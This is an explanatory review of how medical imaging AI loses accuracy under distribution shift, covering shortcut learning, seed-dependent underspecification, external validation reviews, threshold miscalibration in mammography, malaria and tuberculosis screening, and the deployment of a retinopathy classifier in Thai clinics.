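The researchers also tested other explanations. Simpler networks lost as much accuracy on the new films. Networks tested with a stricter label, which counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, also lost as much, so a difference in diagnostic standards was unlikely to be the cause. In an interview for Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek said that changing a network's architecture had little effect, while changing the data had a large one.

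External validation can miss a shortcut that also works at the new hospital. In both data sets used by DeGrave and colleagues, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently, so part of the remaining AUC of 0.70 to 0.76 may come from positioning. DeGrave and colleagues also found that networks can recognise a patient's sex at hospitals they were not trained on. If men are infected more often at both the training hospital and the new one, a network can score above chance at both without detecting the disease.

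*Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) proved that simple linear classifiers can rely on a shortcut even when the real feature, such as a sign of disease, always gives the right answer. Suppose that most cows in the training pictures stand on grass and most camels on sand. A classifier that uses the background needs the animal's shape only for the exceptions, and it can fit a few exceptions with smaller weights than it would need to fit every picture by shape. Standard training favours small weights, so the background keeps some influence. Limited training time has a similar effect, because the background helps with most pictures early on and its influence fades slowly. Experiments in the paper showed both effects in neural networks trained on altered pictures of digits and everyday objects.

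In *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), networks trained with more detailed annotations, instead of one label per film, relied less on shortcuts and improved most on X-rays from outside sources.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that two networks trained in the same way on the same images often fail differently, which suggests that shortcuts are not the whole explanation. Training starts with some parameters set to random values, which depend on a number called the seed. Developers usually regard the choice of seed as unimportant.

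The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs from the United States and India. The networks differed only in the random seed for the last stage of training. Their AUCs were close together on 3,712 standard test images but varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Smaller samples produce more variation by chance, but a statistical test that allowed for this gave a p-value of 0.007. In a detailed comparison of two of the networks, the relation between predicted and actual risk was nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates from the two networks.

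A similar experiment with ten classifiers of skin conditions, trained with different random seeds, gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more between classifiers within some skin types than overall, but the variation was hard to attribute to sampling only for type IV, which is moderately brown (p = 0.03). D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory. They calculated p-values for four skin types, and even if seeds had no effect, four independent tests would have about an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value that low.

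The effect is clearer in ordinary photographs, where samples are much larger. Fifty networks that differed only in their random seed identified the main object in 75.9% of standard test images on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. When the researchers heavily pixelated the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Networks that did slightly better on the standard test did not reliably do better on the pixelated one.

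Language models can also be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, an early language model from Google, by varying the seeds, and trained them to work out which person a pronoun refers to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how strongly each version's associations between gender and profession correlated with the real share of women in each job. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and was almost unrelated to accuracy, so selecting a version by its accuracy would have done little to control how much it stereotyped.

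### Stains, scanners and the choice of hospital

Pathology slides vary in colour because laboratories stain and scan them differently. The best-known test of this shift is Camelyon17-WILDS, part of *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten data sets built around real distribution shifts. The task is to decide whether a small patch of lymph node tissue contains breast cancer. The patches come from ten slides at each of five Dutch hospitals. Developers train networks on slides from three hospitals, use the fourth hospital to choose between versions, and run the final test on the fifth. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

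Over ten seeds, average accuracy was 93.2% on held-out patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. When the researchers moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training set, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so harder slides alone don't explain the low accuracy there. Three training methods designed to handle differences between sources did no better than ordinary training, averaging 59.5% to 68.4%.

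On Camelyon17, the standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 points at the fifth hospital and 5.2 at the training hospitals. The data set is often cited as an example of underspecification because of the first figure, but the second shows that the networks were not equally good even at the training hospitals. Across the *WILDS* data sets, excluding two that measure accuracy on small subgroups, the standard deviation averaged 2.6 points in the new setting and 2.0 in the training setting. *WILDS* suggests that training on several sources and selecting models on a separate one may have limited the problem. Underspecification does cause failures, but how much it matters depends on the task and the training data.

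The researchers chose the fifth hospital as the test because its slides looked the most distinctive, so the 23-point fall there is not an estimate for a typical hospital. The fall at the fourth was about 8 points. The 85,054 test patches also come from ten slides, so they carry much less information than the same number of independent patches would. Experiments like these cannot show how often such failures occur in clinics, because researchers choose the shift, often a severe one. DeGrave and colleagues, for instance, describe the training data they imitated as close to the worst case.

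Developers can reduce the accuracy lost to a shift when they know its cause. *WILDS* cites earlier work in which randomly varying the stain colours during training closed the performance gap on a variant of this data set. Kuhn and Buettner (2025) had less success in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*. They trained four standard networks on four of the Camelyon17 hospitals, and the AUC fell by an average of 7% at the fifth. A language-model agent recommended changes to the training images that imitated differences in staining and tissue preparation. Retraining with these changes recovered at most 15% of the lost accuracy.

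Corrections for unfairness may also fail in new settings. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, studied classifiers of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs that used demographic information as a shortcut. Correcting for this shortcut made the classifiers fairer on data like their training data, but the fairest classifiers on that data were often not the fairest in new settings. Classifiers that encoded the least demographic information tended to be fairer in those settings. A hospital therefore can't assume that a developer's fairness results will hold for its own patients.

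### Accuracy on the line

These experiments might suggest that test scores at home are worthless as a guide to performance elsewhere. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found strong evidence against that. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical methods to large neural networks, and compared each one's accuracy at home and under a distribution shift. On many data sets, the models that did better at home also did better elsewhere, and the relation was close to a straight line:

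Φ⁻¹(accuracy in the new setting) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy at home) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and a and b are constants for a given pair of settings. Miller and colleagues measured the fit by R², the share of the variation in transformed accuracy that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, test set collected again (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
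| Larger photographs, test set collected again (ImageNet-V2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the number of training images generally moved it along the line relating scores in the original setting to scores in the new one. For these shifts, a developer who picks the model with the best score in the original setting will usually get one of the best models for the new setting.

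But the line usually lies below the line of equal accuracy. If a were 1 and b were −0.5, for example, a model with 90% accuracy at home would have 78% in the new setting, and one with 95% would have 87%. The home test ranks the two correctly, but both make more than twice as many errors in the new setting as at home. The ranking is enough to choose between two products, but to decide whether either is safe to use, a clinic needs the actual error rate in the new setting. That rate depends on a and b, and estimating them again requires new labels or an assumption.

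The ranking can also fail when models are closely matched. Miller and colleagues' models ranged from poor to excellent, and a little scatter hardly lowers R² over such a wide range. D'Amour and colleagues compared networks with almost equal in-distribution scores, and the differences between seeds under shift were large enough to hide any trend. The two findings are compatible. An in-distribution test can separate a weak model from a strong one, but it may be little help in choosing between several strong ones, as buyers often must.

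The line also doesn't hold for every shift. Camelyon17 was the only medical task in Miller and colleagues' study and one of its main exceptions. Among models with about 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the fifth hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Strongly altering the training images reduced it, but prior training on ordinary photographs did not strengthen the relation between the two accuracies. One exception doesn't show that medical images are generally different, but it is a good reason for hospitals not to assume that the line holds.

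### When better scores at home mean worse scores elsewhere

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that the usual positive correlation between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under shift can become negative. In their experiments, this happened only when the models memorised wrong training labels and the images also contained features that were irrelevant to the task or predicted the answer only in the training data.

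In one experiment, researchers artificially linked the type of building or land in satellite images to the region of the world, gave many of the images wrong labels, and trained more than 400 models. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy in the original setting tended to have lower accuracy in the new one. When the labels were correct, models with higher accuracy in one setting tended to have higher accuracy in the other, even though the link to region remained. The same was true, though less strongly, of models that had not fully memorised the wrong labels.

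The explanation is that a model can fit a wrongly labelled image only by using some peculiarity of it that has nothing to do with the right answer. These peculiarities do little harm at home, but a distribution shift can push many of them in the same direction. Sanyal and colleagues prove a version of this for linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and answer "yes" if the total is positive. For any case with a positive total before the shift:

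probability that the shift changes the answer to "no" ≥ 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ = k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²)

Here k is the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses, and τ and M are the lower and upper bounds on the size of their weights. The shift pushes against the "yes" answer by γ on average, with random variation σ, and C is the largest positive total. The theorem requires C to be at most τγk. If τ, M and σ are 1, γ is 0.5 and C is 10, the shift changes at least 71% of "yes" answers with 40 irrelevant features and more than 99.9% with 100.

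More training data can reduce a model's accuracy under distribution shift, because a larger training set with the same share of wrong labels contains more of them to memorise. In a simulation with linear classifiers and noisy labels, adding data improved accuracy on data from the training distribution but reduced it on shifted data.

Medical data could plausibly meet both conditions. Zech and colleagues' networks could recognise the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray, and software had extracted many of the labels from written reports, which introduces errors. But Sanyal and colleagues tested digits and satellite images and added the wrong labels on purpose. Developers of medical classifiers also commonly stop training when performance on the validation set stops improving, as Zech and colleagues did, which limits memorisation. The reversal could explain why a model with a better test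 score does worse in a clinic, but it's not something to expect by default.

### Larger models and broader data

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Zech and colleagues used one with about 7 million parameters and shrank the X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels. Developers of newer systems often start from a foundation model, a large network trained on a broad collection of images, and adapt it to particular tasks. Broader training could reduce the performance gap between hospitals by exposing the network to more stains and scanners.

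D'Amour and colleagues had already found that scale helps under distribution shift but does not stop models with nearly equal test scores from performing differently. Besides their standard networks, they tested a larger one first trained on 300 million photographs. It classified 55.5% of heavily pixelated images correctly, compared with 19.7% for the smaller networks. On images with reduced contrast, however, the larger network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.9 points between seeds, compared with 0.1 on the standard test.

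Pathology foundation models trained on slides from many hospitals still encode which hospital a slide came from. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten of them. For each image, they checked the tissue type and hospital of the images that the model represented most similarly. Images of the same tissue type from a different hospital outnumbered images of a different type from the same hospital in only one model, and only slightly.

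*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models and data from 34 medical centres. Every model was affected, some much more than others, and the weaknesses could cause serious diagnostic errors in classifiers built on these models. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its representations afterwards reduced the risk considerably but did not eliminate it.

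## Retrospective tests on new devices, stains and hospitals

Laboratory experiments can show why a classifier fails, but not how much accuracy finished programs usually lose at another hospital. To measure that loss, researchers run a program on stored images from the new hospital and compare its answers with diagnoses doctors have already made. These retrospective tests are quick and cheap, and they put no patient at risk because nobody acts on the program's answers.

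Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022), in *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, reviewed 83 studies that tested deep-learning programs on both the developers' own data and outside data. Of the 86 programs, 70 (81%) did worse on the outside data. AuntMinnie's news report on the review, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, gives the full distribution.

| Change in AUC on outside data | Share of programs |
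|---|---|
| Rose by 0.10 or more | 1.1% |
| Rose by 0.05 to 0.10 | 3.5% |
| Changed by less than 0.05 | 46.5% |
| Fell by 0.05 to 0.10 | 24.4% |
| Fell by 0.10 or more | 24.4% |

A fall of 0.10 in AUC is large. Given one patient with the disease and one without, a program with an AUC of 0.90 ranks them in the wrong order one time in ten. At 0.80, it does so two times in ten.

Chance can't explain the pattern, because it would produce about as many gains as losses, and 42 programs lost at least 0.05 in AUC while only four gained as much. A single program could easily gain or lose 0.05 by chance, since the outside data sets were smaller than the developers' own, and with 50 ill and 50 healthy patients, an AUC of 0.85 has a standard error of about 0.04. Distribution shift may not be the only cause of the losses, because some developers may have reported inflated scores from the data they used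 to choose between versions.

Another systematic review, *Radiology artificial intelligence*, compared internal and external validation results for 77 studies. Performance was 6% lower on average in external validation, with changes ranging from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss. Only 31% of all the studies in the review used external validation.

Newer results are mixed. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) found only six studies of CT and MRI programs since 2022 that met its criteria. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. The paper concludes that specificity falls most, by up to 24 percentage points, but this rests on one study of neck fractures in older patients. Specificity fell by one point in one of the other three studies for which the paper lists it, and rose in the other two.

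*Imaging-Based AI for Predicting Pathological Complete Response in Esophageal Cancer* covers programs that predict from scans whether treatment has eliminated a tumour. Between 2019 and 2026, their AUCs rose slightly on the developers' own data but tended to fall on outside data. The decline is uncertain because there were only 16 outside tests.

A hospital buying a program would like to know how much to subtract from its published score. Yu and colleagues looked for study characteristics that went with larger or smaller losses and found none. *Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization* (2026) tried to predict the loss in 100 studies from 13 features, such as the size of the training set and the type of network. The predictions were worse than assuming every program loses the average amount. This is weak evidence, because the literature search reportedly produced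 exactly 100 records and every one qualified, which is hard to believe for a decade of work. But it agrees with the earlier review, and a plausible reason for both results is that the loss depends on how the old and new settings differ, while the features that studies report mostly describe the program and its training data.

### A cervical classifier on a new phone

The classifier that never labeled an image from a new phone "normal" is a well-documented example of a severe loss of performance. Ahmed and colleagues developed it with 17,013 images of 9,462 women, taken with either a cerviscope (a film camera made for photographing the cervix) or a digital single-lens reflex camera. They then tested it on 1,669 images of 580 women in six countries, all taken with one phone model, the Samsung Galaxy J8. In a separate experiment, they trained a new version on data that included phone images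 from five of the countries and tested it on images from the sixth, Bolivia.

| Test | AUC, normal against the rest | AUC, precancer or cancer against the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar cameras | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| New phone, no retraining | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Phone in the training data, Bolivia not | 0.70 | 0.79 |

The AUC fell with the phone, so the program was ranking the women badly, and no new operating threshold could have restored its accuracy. A uniform upward shift in scores could explain the missing "normal" answers, but not the lower AUC.

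The program's consistency did not reveal the problem. Ahmed and colleagues compared its scores for several photographs of the same woman from the same visit, on a scale from 0 (normal) to 2 (precancer or cancer). Their measure of the spread between repeat photographs was 0.24 on the familiar cameras and 0.36 on the phone, and they describe both as strong repeatability. A useful test must be repeatable, but repeatability is weak evidence of accuracy, since a program that gave every woman the same score would be perfectly repeatable. They also measured the share of women who get "normal" for one photograph and "precancer" for another, which is zero, the best possible result, for any program that never rates a photograph "normal".

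Retraining helped a great deal. The researchers added phone images to the training data in steps and tested each new version on 230 other women. Both AUCs rose to a plateau of about 0.9. In the series with two normal and two indeterminate cases for each precancer, the program misclassified 65.7% of test cases after training on added images from 65 women, and 27.8% after training on added images from 350. The worst errors, calling a normal cervix precancerous or the reverse, did not decline steadily. They ranged from 4.4% to 11.3% of cases and were 6.0% at the last step.

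The plateau of 0.9 may also be too optimistic, because the mix of diagnoses differed widely between countries. All 154 women from Brazil were in the "precancer or cancer" class, compared with 2 of the 100 from Cameroon. By the counts in the paper, ranking the women by country alone would give an AUC of about 0.92 on either question across the whole phone collection. The retrained versions had training images from the same six countries as the test images, so they could have gained from recognising a country's lighting or equipment, much as the pneumonia networks of Zech and colleagues gained from recognising the hospital. The results don't prove that they did, but in the Bolivian test, where differences between countries could not help, the AUCs were only 0.70 and 0.79.

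### Phone, country or choice of patients

Ahmed and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that the device affects their program more than geography does, and that a clinic in a new country need not retrain the program if the training data already include the clinic's camera. Once the training data included the phone, the AUC for precancer in an unfamiliar country was 0.79, close to the 0.82 on the familiar cameras. But the AUC for recognising a normal cervix was 0.70, much closer to the result of the failed test than to the original 0.88. The Bolivian group also included only 15 women with precancer or cancer, so the 0.79 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

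The countries and the selection of patients changed along with the phone, so the failed test did not isolate the phone's effect either. The Brazilian women were about to have surgery for confirmed lesions. A health worker had already seen something suspicious in the women photographed in Cameroon, Kenya and Thailand, and those in Bolivia had tested positive for HPV. Desai and colleagues warn that a program for general screening may not suit referred patients, who have more visual abnormalities whatever their final diagnosis. Some of the fall from 0.88 to 0.65 could therefore have occurred even with the old cameras. In the researchers' map of image features, pictures from the phone formed a separate cluster, while pictures from different countries overlapped. This shows that the network represented the phone's images differently, but not that the difference caused the errors.

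Better evidence about devices comes from a screening programme in Zambia, where nurses used two Samsung phones, the Galaxy A21s and the J8. In *Internal validation of Automated Visual Evaluation (AVE) on smartphone images*, a classifier trained on A21s images had an AUC of 0.91 on images from that phone and 0.79 on J8 images. The country, clinics and diagnostic standard were the same for both phones. A classifier trained on J8 images had an AUC of only 0.83 on A21s images, which suggests that the first classifier's drop was not only due to the J8 images being harder. Differences in the amount of training data may explain part of the gap between 0.83 and 0.91.

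Images from the old phone, the J8, still reduced the number needed from the new one, the A21s. A classifier trained on 790 A21s images had an AUC of 0.87, and so did one trained on 1,041 J8 images and 197 A21s images, about a quarter as many from the new phone. But manufacturers replace phone models every few years, so a screening programme that uses phones would have to collect new labelled images repeatedly.

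### A good ranking with the wrong threshold

Researchers tested Mia, a commercial program that reads mammograms (breast X-rays), on 55,916 routine screening visits in the Grampian region of Scotland from 2016 to 2019. Mia ranked the women very well, with an AUC of 0.95. But at the threshold its maker had set in advance, it would have recalled 48.3% of the women in the final test group for further examination, compared with the 5.0% that the screening service recalled.

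The AUC did not reveal the problem because it does not depend on the threshold. Suppose scores average 0 for healthy women and 2.3 for women with cancer, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.2 gives 86% sensitivity and 88% specificity. If a different X-ray machine adds 1.1 to every score, the women are still ranked in the same order and the AUC is still about 0.95. But at the same threshold, sensitivity rises to 99% and specificity falls to 54%. The real figures in Grampian were similar, at 98.3% and 52.1%.

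Mia's developers had used mammograms from four manufacturers, including the maker of Grampian's machines, but had not evaluated the program on Grampian's model of machine. The company therefore used local mammograms with known outcomes to calculate a new threshold. The researchers applied it and found that Mia's recall rate had jumped on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The dates matched an upgrade to the machines' own software. Mia had not changed, but it would have recalled 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Recalls by the first doctor to read each mammogram showed no such jump.

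With separate thresholds for the old and new machine software, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women. This would have avoided about 16,000 recalls among 45,444 visits, but Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 298 without the separate thresholds. The first doctors to read the scans caught 261 and recalled 5.4% of women. Mia would also have flagged 47 of 138 cancers that the service missed and that were found between screening rounds. Deciding whether that justifies more than twice as many recalls as the doctors made requires a judgement about harms.

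Correcting a threshold is much easier than retraining a program, but it still needs diagnoses. The company's local data included 200 confirmed cancers. At Grampian's rate of about 8 per 1,000 visits, a clinic would have to screen about 25,000 women to find that many.

### Badly prepared malaria slides

The way technicians prepare a sample can also make a threshold unreliable. The EasyScan GO is an automated microscope that searches stained blood for malaria parasites. Its software counts the objects that look like parasites and reports malaria if their ratio to white blood cells exceeds a threshold. Debris on a badly prepared slide can look like parasites and push a healthy person's ratio over that threshold. The staining differences in Camelyon17 mainly changed the colours of tissue rather than adding false targets like these.

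*Field evaluation of the diagnostic performance of EasyScan GO* (Das, Vongpromek and colleagues, 2022) tested the device on 2,250 slides from 11 countries. None of the sites had supplied training slides. The developers had chosen a threshold that gave 90% specificity on slides from the training sites. At the new sites, specificity was 75.6%, so the device gave false alarms for about 24% of healthy people instead of 10%. Specificity was 85.1% on good-quality slides, which suggests that poor preparation accounts for up to two thirds of the shortfall. This is a rough estimate, because the good slides may have come from laboratories that were better in other ways.

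Sensitivity was 91.1%, but it depended heavily on how many parasites were in the blood. The device detected 57% of infections with fewer than 200 parasites per microlitre and about 95% of heavier ones. Only about a tenth of the infected patients had such light infections. If half had, overall sensitivity would have been about 76%, with the same device and equally good slides.

The device had done better in an earlier test. In *Performance of a fully‐automated system on a WHO malaria microscopy evaluation*, Horning, Delahunt and colleagues (2021) ran it on slides of the kind that the World Health Organization (WHO) uses to examine human microscopists. It correctly identified whether malaria was present on 33 of 35 slides, which corresponds to the highest of four grades. In the field study, the same version of the software had an overall accuracy of about 82%.

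The examination was hard in one respect, because several slides had very few parasites. But the slides came from a reference collection that 12 expert microscopists had checked, and the developers had tuned the final settings partly on 48 other slides from that collection. Only 20 slides had no malaria, so even with no false alarms on them, the device's actual false-alarm rate could have been as high as 14%. When a microscopist takes such an examination, the graders assume that the person can also read ordinary slides, and this assumption was partly wrong for the device.

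### One tuberculosis threshold for different patients

Programs that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays give a score, usually from 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and the health service sets the threshold for sending a patient for a laboratory test. According to *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding*, these programs have performed about as well as human readers in both clinics and community screening. But the best threshold differs between populations. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* notes that the WHO advises against using one threshold everywhere and recommends local studies to choose it.

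Health workers in Maputo, Mozambique, used a computer program to check chest X-rays of patients with advanced HIV disease for tuberculosis, at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* compared the results with the diagnoses in the patients' records. The program cleared 92% of patients without tuberculosis but missed 58 of the 116 who had it. Almost half of the patients in the analysis had the disease, so a patient with a negative result still had about a one in three chance of having it.

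A lower threshold would have solved only part of the problem. The program rated 68 X-rays as suggestive of tuberculosis, 27 as abnormal in some other way and 143 as normal, with an average score of 0.07 in the last group. Even if all 27 patients in the middle group had tuberculosis, at least 31 missed cases were among the X-rays rated normal. Severe HIV disease can hide the usual signs of tuberculosis in the lungs, and clinics need a different test when the image contains little evidence of disease.

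A screening project in Uganda lowered its threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 and then to 0.1 for research purposes. *Optimizing implementation of artificial intelligence-informed digital X-ray screening for tuberculosis* reports that, of 15,375 people X-rayed, 1,748 had a valid sputum test, and 157 of those tested positive. Staff did not offer the test to people who scored below the threshold, so the researchers had to assume how many of them had tuberculosis. In the main analysis, they assumed that nobody below 0.1 did. In another, they assumed that 0.5% did, which would add 50 missed cases for every 10,000 such people and make the program look considerably less sensitive. This gap is common. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* notes that most earlier studies either tested people with symptoms or, among people without them, tested only those with suspicious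 X-rays.

A good result for one product is also poor evidence about another. *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software* (Hall, 2026) describes a comparison of seven commercial programs for detecting lung cancer on the same set of chest X-rays. Their sensitivity ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. Different thresholds may explain some of this range, but a hospital using a program at its standard settings would still miss cancers at the corresponding rate.

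### Ultrasound: new operators, but few tests on new probes

An ultrasound image depends partly on the person holding the probe. A slightly different angle can miss the diseased area, and the probe and its settings affect how tissue looks. A program therefore has to work for new operators as well as new equipment.

There is some evidence about operators. *From Echocardiography to CT/MRI* describes a study in which nurse assistants using a handheld device with AI guidance captured images good enough for diagnosis in 87.5% of cases. In a separate pilot, nurses with AI guidance detected heart dysfunction with 92% sensitivity. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of ultrasound and other portable imaging, of which 13 examined whether non-specialists could take over specialists' work. With AI assistance, non-specialists consistently performed about as well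 as specialists, in some cases after an hour or less of training.

None of those 20 studies validated a program across different contexts. *Beyond Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, a review of AI guidance for ultrasound, likewise describes external validation across devices, sites and patients as limited, and says equipment settings and patients' body build could reduce performance elsewhere. The successes with nurses show that a program can work with less experienced operators on the equipment in the study, but not how well it would work with a different probe. The cervical results from Zambia are a reason to test that.

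### Programs that kept their accuracy

Almost half of the programs in Yu and colleagues' review changed by less than 0.05 on outside data, so a large loss is not inevitable. One of the stronger positive results comes from a test of RBfracture, a commercial program that finds broken bones in the arms and legs. According to AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals*, researchers ran it on X-rays from 500 patients at each of three hospitals, in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands. The patients were consecutive, so nobody could have picked easy cases. Sensitivity was between 80% and 86%, and specificity between 93% and 96%.

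At one hospital, the program missed one in four wrist and hand fractures (75% sensitivity), while its sensitivity at the other two was 91% to 94%. A buyer who saw only the overall figures would not have known this. All three hospitals are in wealthy neighbouring countries, so the test provides little evidence about clinics with older X-ray machines or fewer trained staff.

Several of the programs that Suleman and colleagues reviewed also kept most of their accuracy. One that classified bone tumours was right in 92.3% of cases on internal data and 91.1% on outside data. Another, for chest scans, had AUCs of 0.91 and 0.90. A program for multiple sclerosis had an AUC of 0.836 on outside data after ordinary training, and 0.933 after its developers added artificial lesions to the training images. Suleman and colleagues suggest that training on data from several hospitals also helps. This is reasonable,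 but six studies of different diseases can't establish it, and the larger review by Yu and colleagues found no study characteristic associated with smaller losses in accuracy.

### Selected images and unpublished failures

Retrospective tests use existing images, after researchers have removed some. The Zambian study left out women without a sharp picture from the A21s. Exclusions like this can make a test too easy, because a nurse in a busy clinic will sometimes take blurred pictures. Selection can also make a test too hard, if the collection has more doubtful cases than ordinary screening would.

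The diagnoses can be incomplete in a way that favours the program. In Zambia, doctors took tissue samples only from women with visible lesions, and the researchers counted everyone else as healthy. If neither the nurse nor the program detected a lesion, the program's answer was counted as correct. The researchers say the measured sensitivity of 85% is probably too high for this reason. Early results from a follow-up study, in which all women with HPV were referred for tissue examination, also suggest that it is too high.

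Publication bias may make the reviews' averages too optimistic, because developers have little reason to publish a test in which their product failed. It may also make them too pessimistic, since independent researchers may find a dramatic failure easier to publish than an unremarkable success. Yu and colleagues list publication bias as a possible limitation. They also advise caution about programs that do better on outside data, because some of the "outside" images may have been used in development.

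Finally, tests on stored images can't show how people will use the program. Nobody in Grampian had to decide whether to trust Mia when it disagreed with two doctors, and no patient had to travel for an unnecessary appointment. Only three of the 83 studies in Yu and colleagues' review collected any data prospectively, meaning from new patients under a plan made in advance. Retinal screening in Thailand and India is one of the few areas where researchers have studied a program in working clinics.

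## Prospective studies in working clinics

Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. Nurses in the national screening programme photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results can take up to ten weeks. Google built a classifier that could return a result within minutes. Researchers tested it in Thailand on stored photographs and later on patients as they arrived, so we can see what testing on stored photographs missed.

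### High accuracy on stored photographs

In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a large external validation, Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2018) tested the classifier on photographs of 7,517 patients from all 13 of Thailand's health regions, taken with cameras from six manufacturers. It detected disease of at least moderate severity with 97.0% sensitivity and 95.7% specificity. The nurses, technicians and ophthalmologists who grade images for the programme had 98.2% specificity but only 74.0% sensitivity, and their sensitivity ranged from 41% to 95% between regions.

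The figures are probably a little too high, for the same reason as in the Zambian cervical study. Specialists rechecked only a sample of the images on which the classifier and the local grader agreed, so a diseased eye that both had missed usually counted as healthy.

A more important limitation is that the accuracy figures exclude 4,595 of the 29,943 photographs (15%), which the local grader, the classifier or both judged ungradable. In a clinic, someone still has to decide what to do next for a patient whose photograph is ungradable.

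### What happened in eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the classifier in eleven Thai clinics and interviewed them about it. The researchers visited regularly over eight months, while a separate study measured the classifier's accuracy.

The developers had designed the classifier to reject photographs below a certain quality, because a blurred or dark area can hide signs of disease. The MIT Technology Review article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that the classifier rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They also had to upload every image over the clinic's internet connection, because the program ran on remote servers. Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI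 fell short in real-life tests* reports that each upload took 60 to 90 seconds. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

At first, the study's rules sent every patient with a refused image to a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not take time off work. Nurses were frustrated when they believed a refused image showed a healthy eye, and they sometimes spent time retaking or editing it. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral might cause them hardship. If so, patients who lived far from a hospital may be underrepresented in the accuracy results.

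The refusals were not necessarily mistakes. In the test on stored images, specialists reviewed a sample of photographs whose quality the classifier and the local grader had judged differently, and they agreed with the classifier 71.5% of the time. The planners of that test had also expected about 20% of images to be ungradable, so the number of refusals was not very surprising. The difficulty was the rule that patients with unusable photographs were automatically referred. Suppose that the classifier clears 95.7% of healthy patients with usable photographs, and that a fifth of healthy patients have unusable ones. Only 0.8 × 95.7%, or about 77%, of healthy patients then go home without a referral. This is the specificity that matters to the hospital, even though the classifier is as accurate as in the published test.

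The team could therefore fix part of the problem without changing the classifier. According to Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, they changed the rules so that an eye specialist first reviewed each refused image alongside the patient's medical records. Only patients who needed a referral then had to travel.

### The classifier's accuracy on arriving patients

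In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) used the classifier at nine primary care sites from December 2018 to March 2020 and gave patients its results immediately. A retina specialist also checked each image as a safeguard. Among the 7,651 patients analysed, the classifier had 91.4% sensitivity and 95.4% specificity for vision-threatening disease.

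The fairer comparison for the 91.4% sensitivity is the separate result for sight-threatening disease in the test on stored images, because the earlier 97.0% also covers moderate disease.

| Vision-threatening disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, stored images | 92.7% | 97.6% |
| Classifier, arriving patients | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional graders, stored images | 60.3% | 99.7% |
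| Retina specialists, arriving patients | 84.8% | 95.5% |

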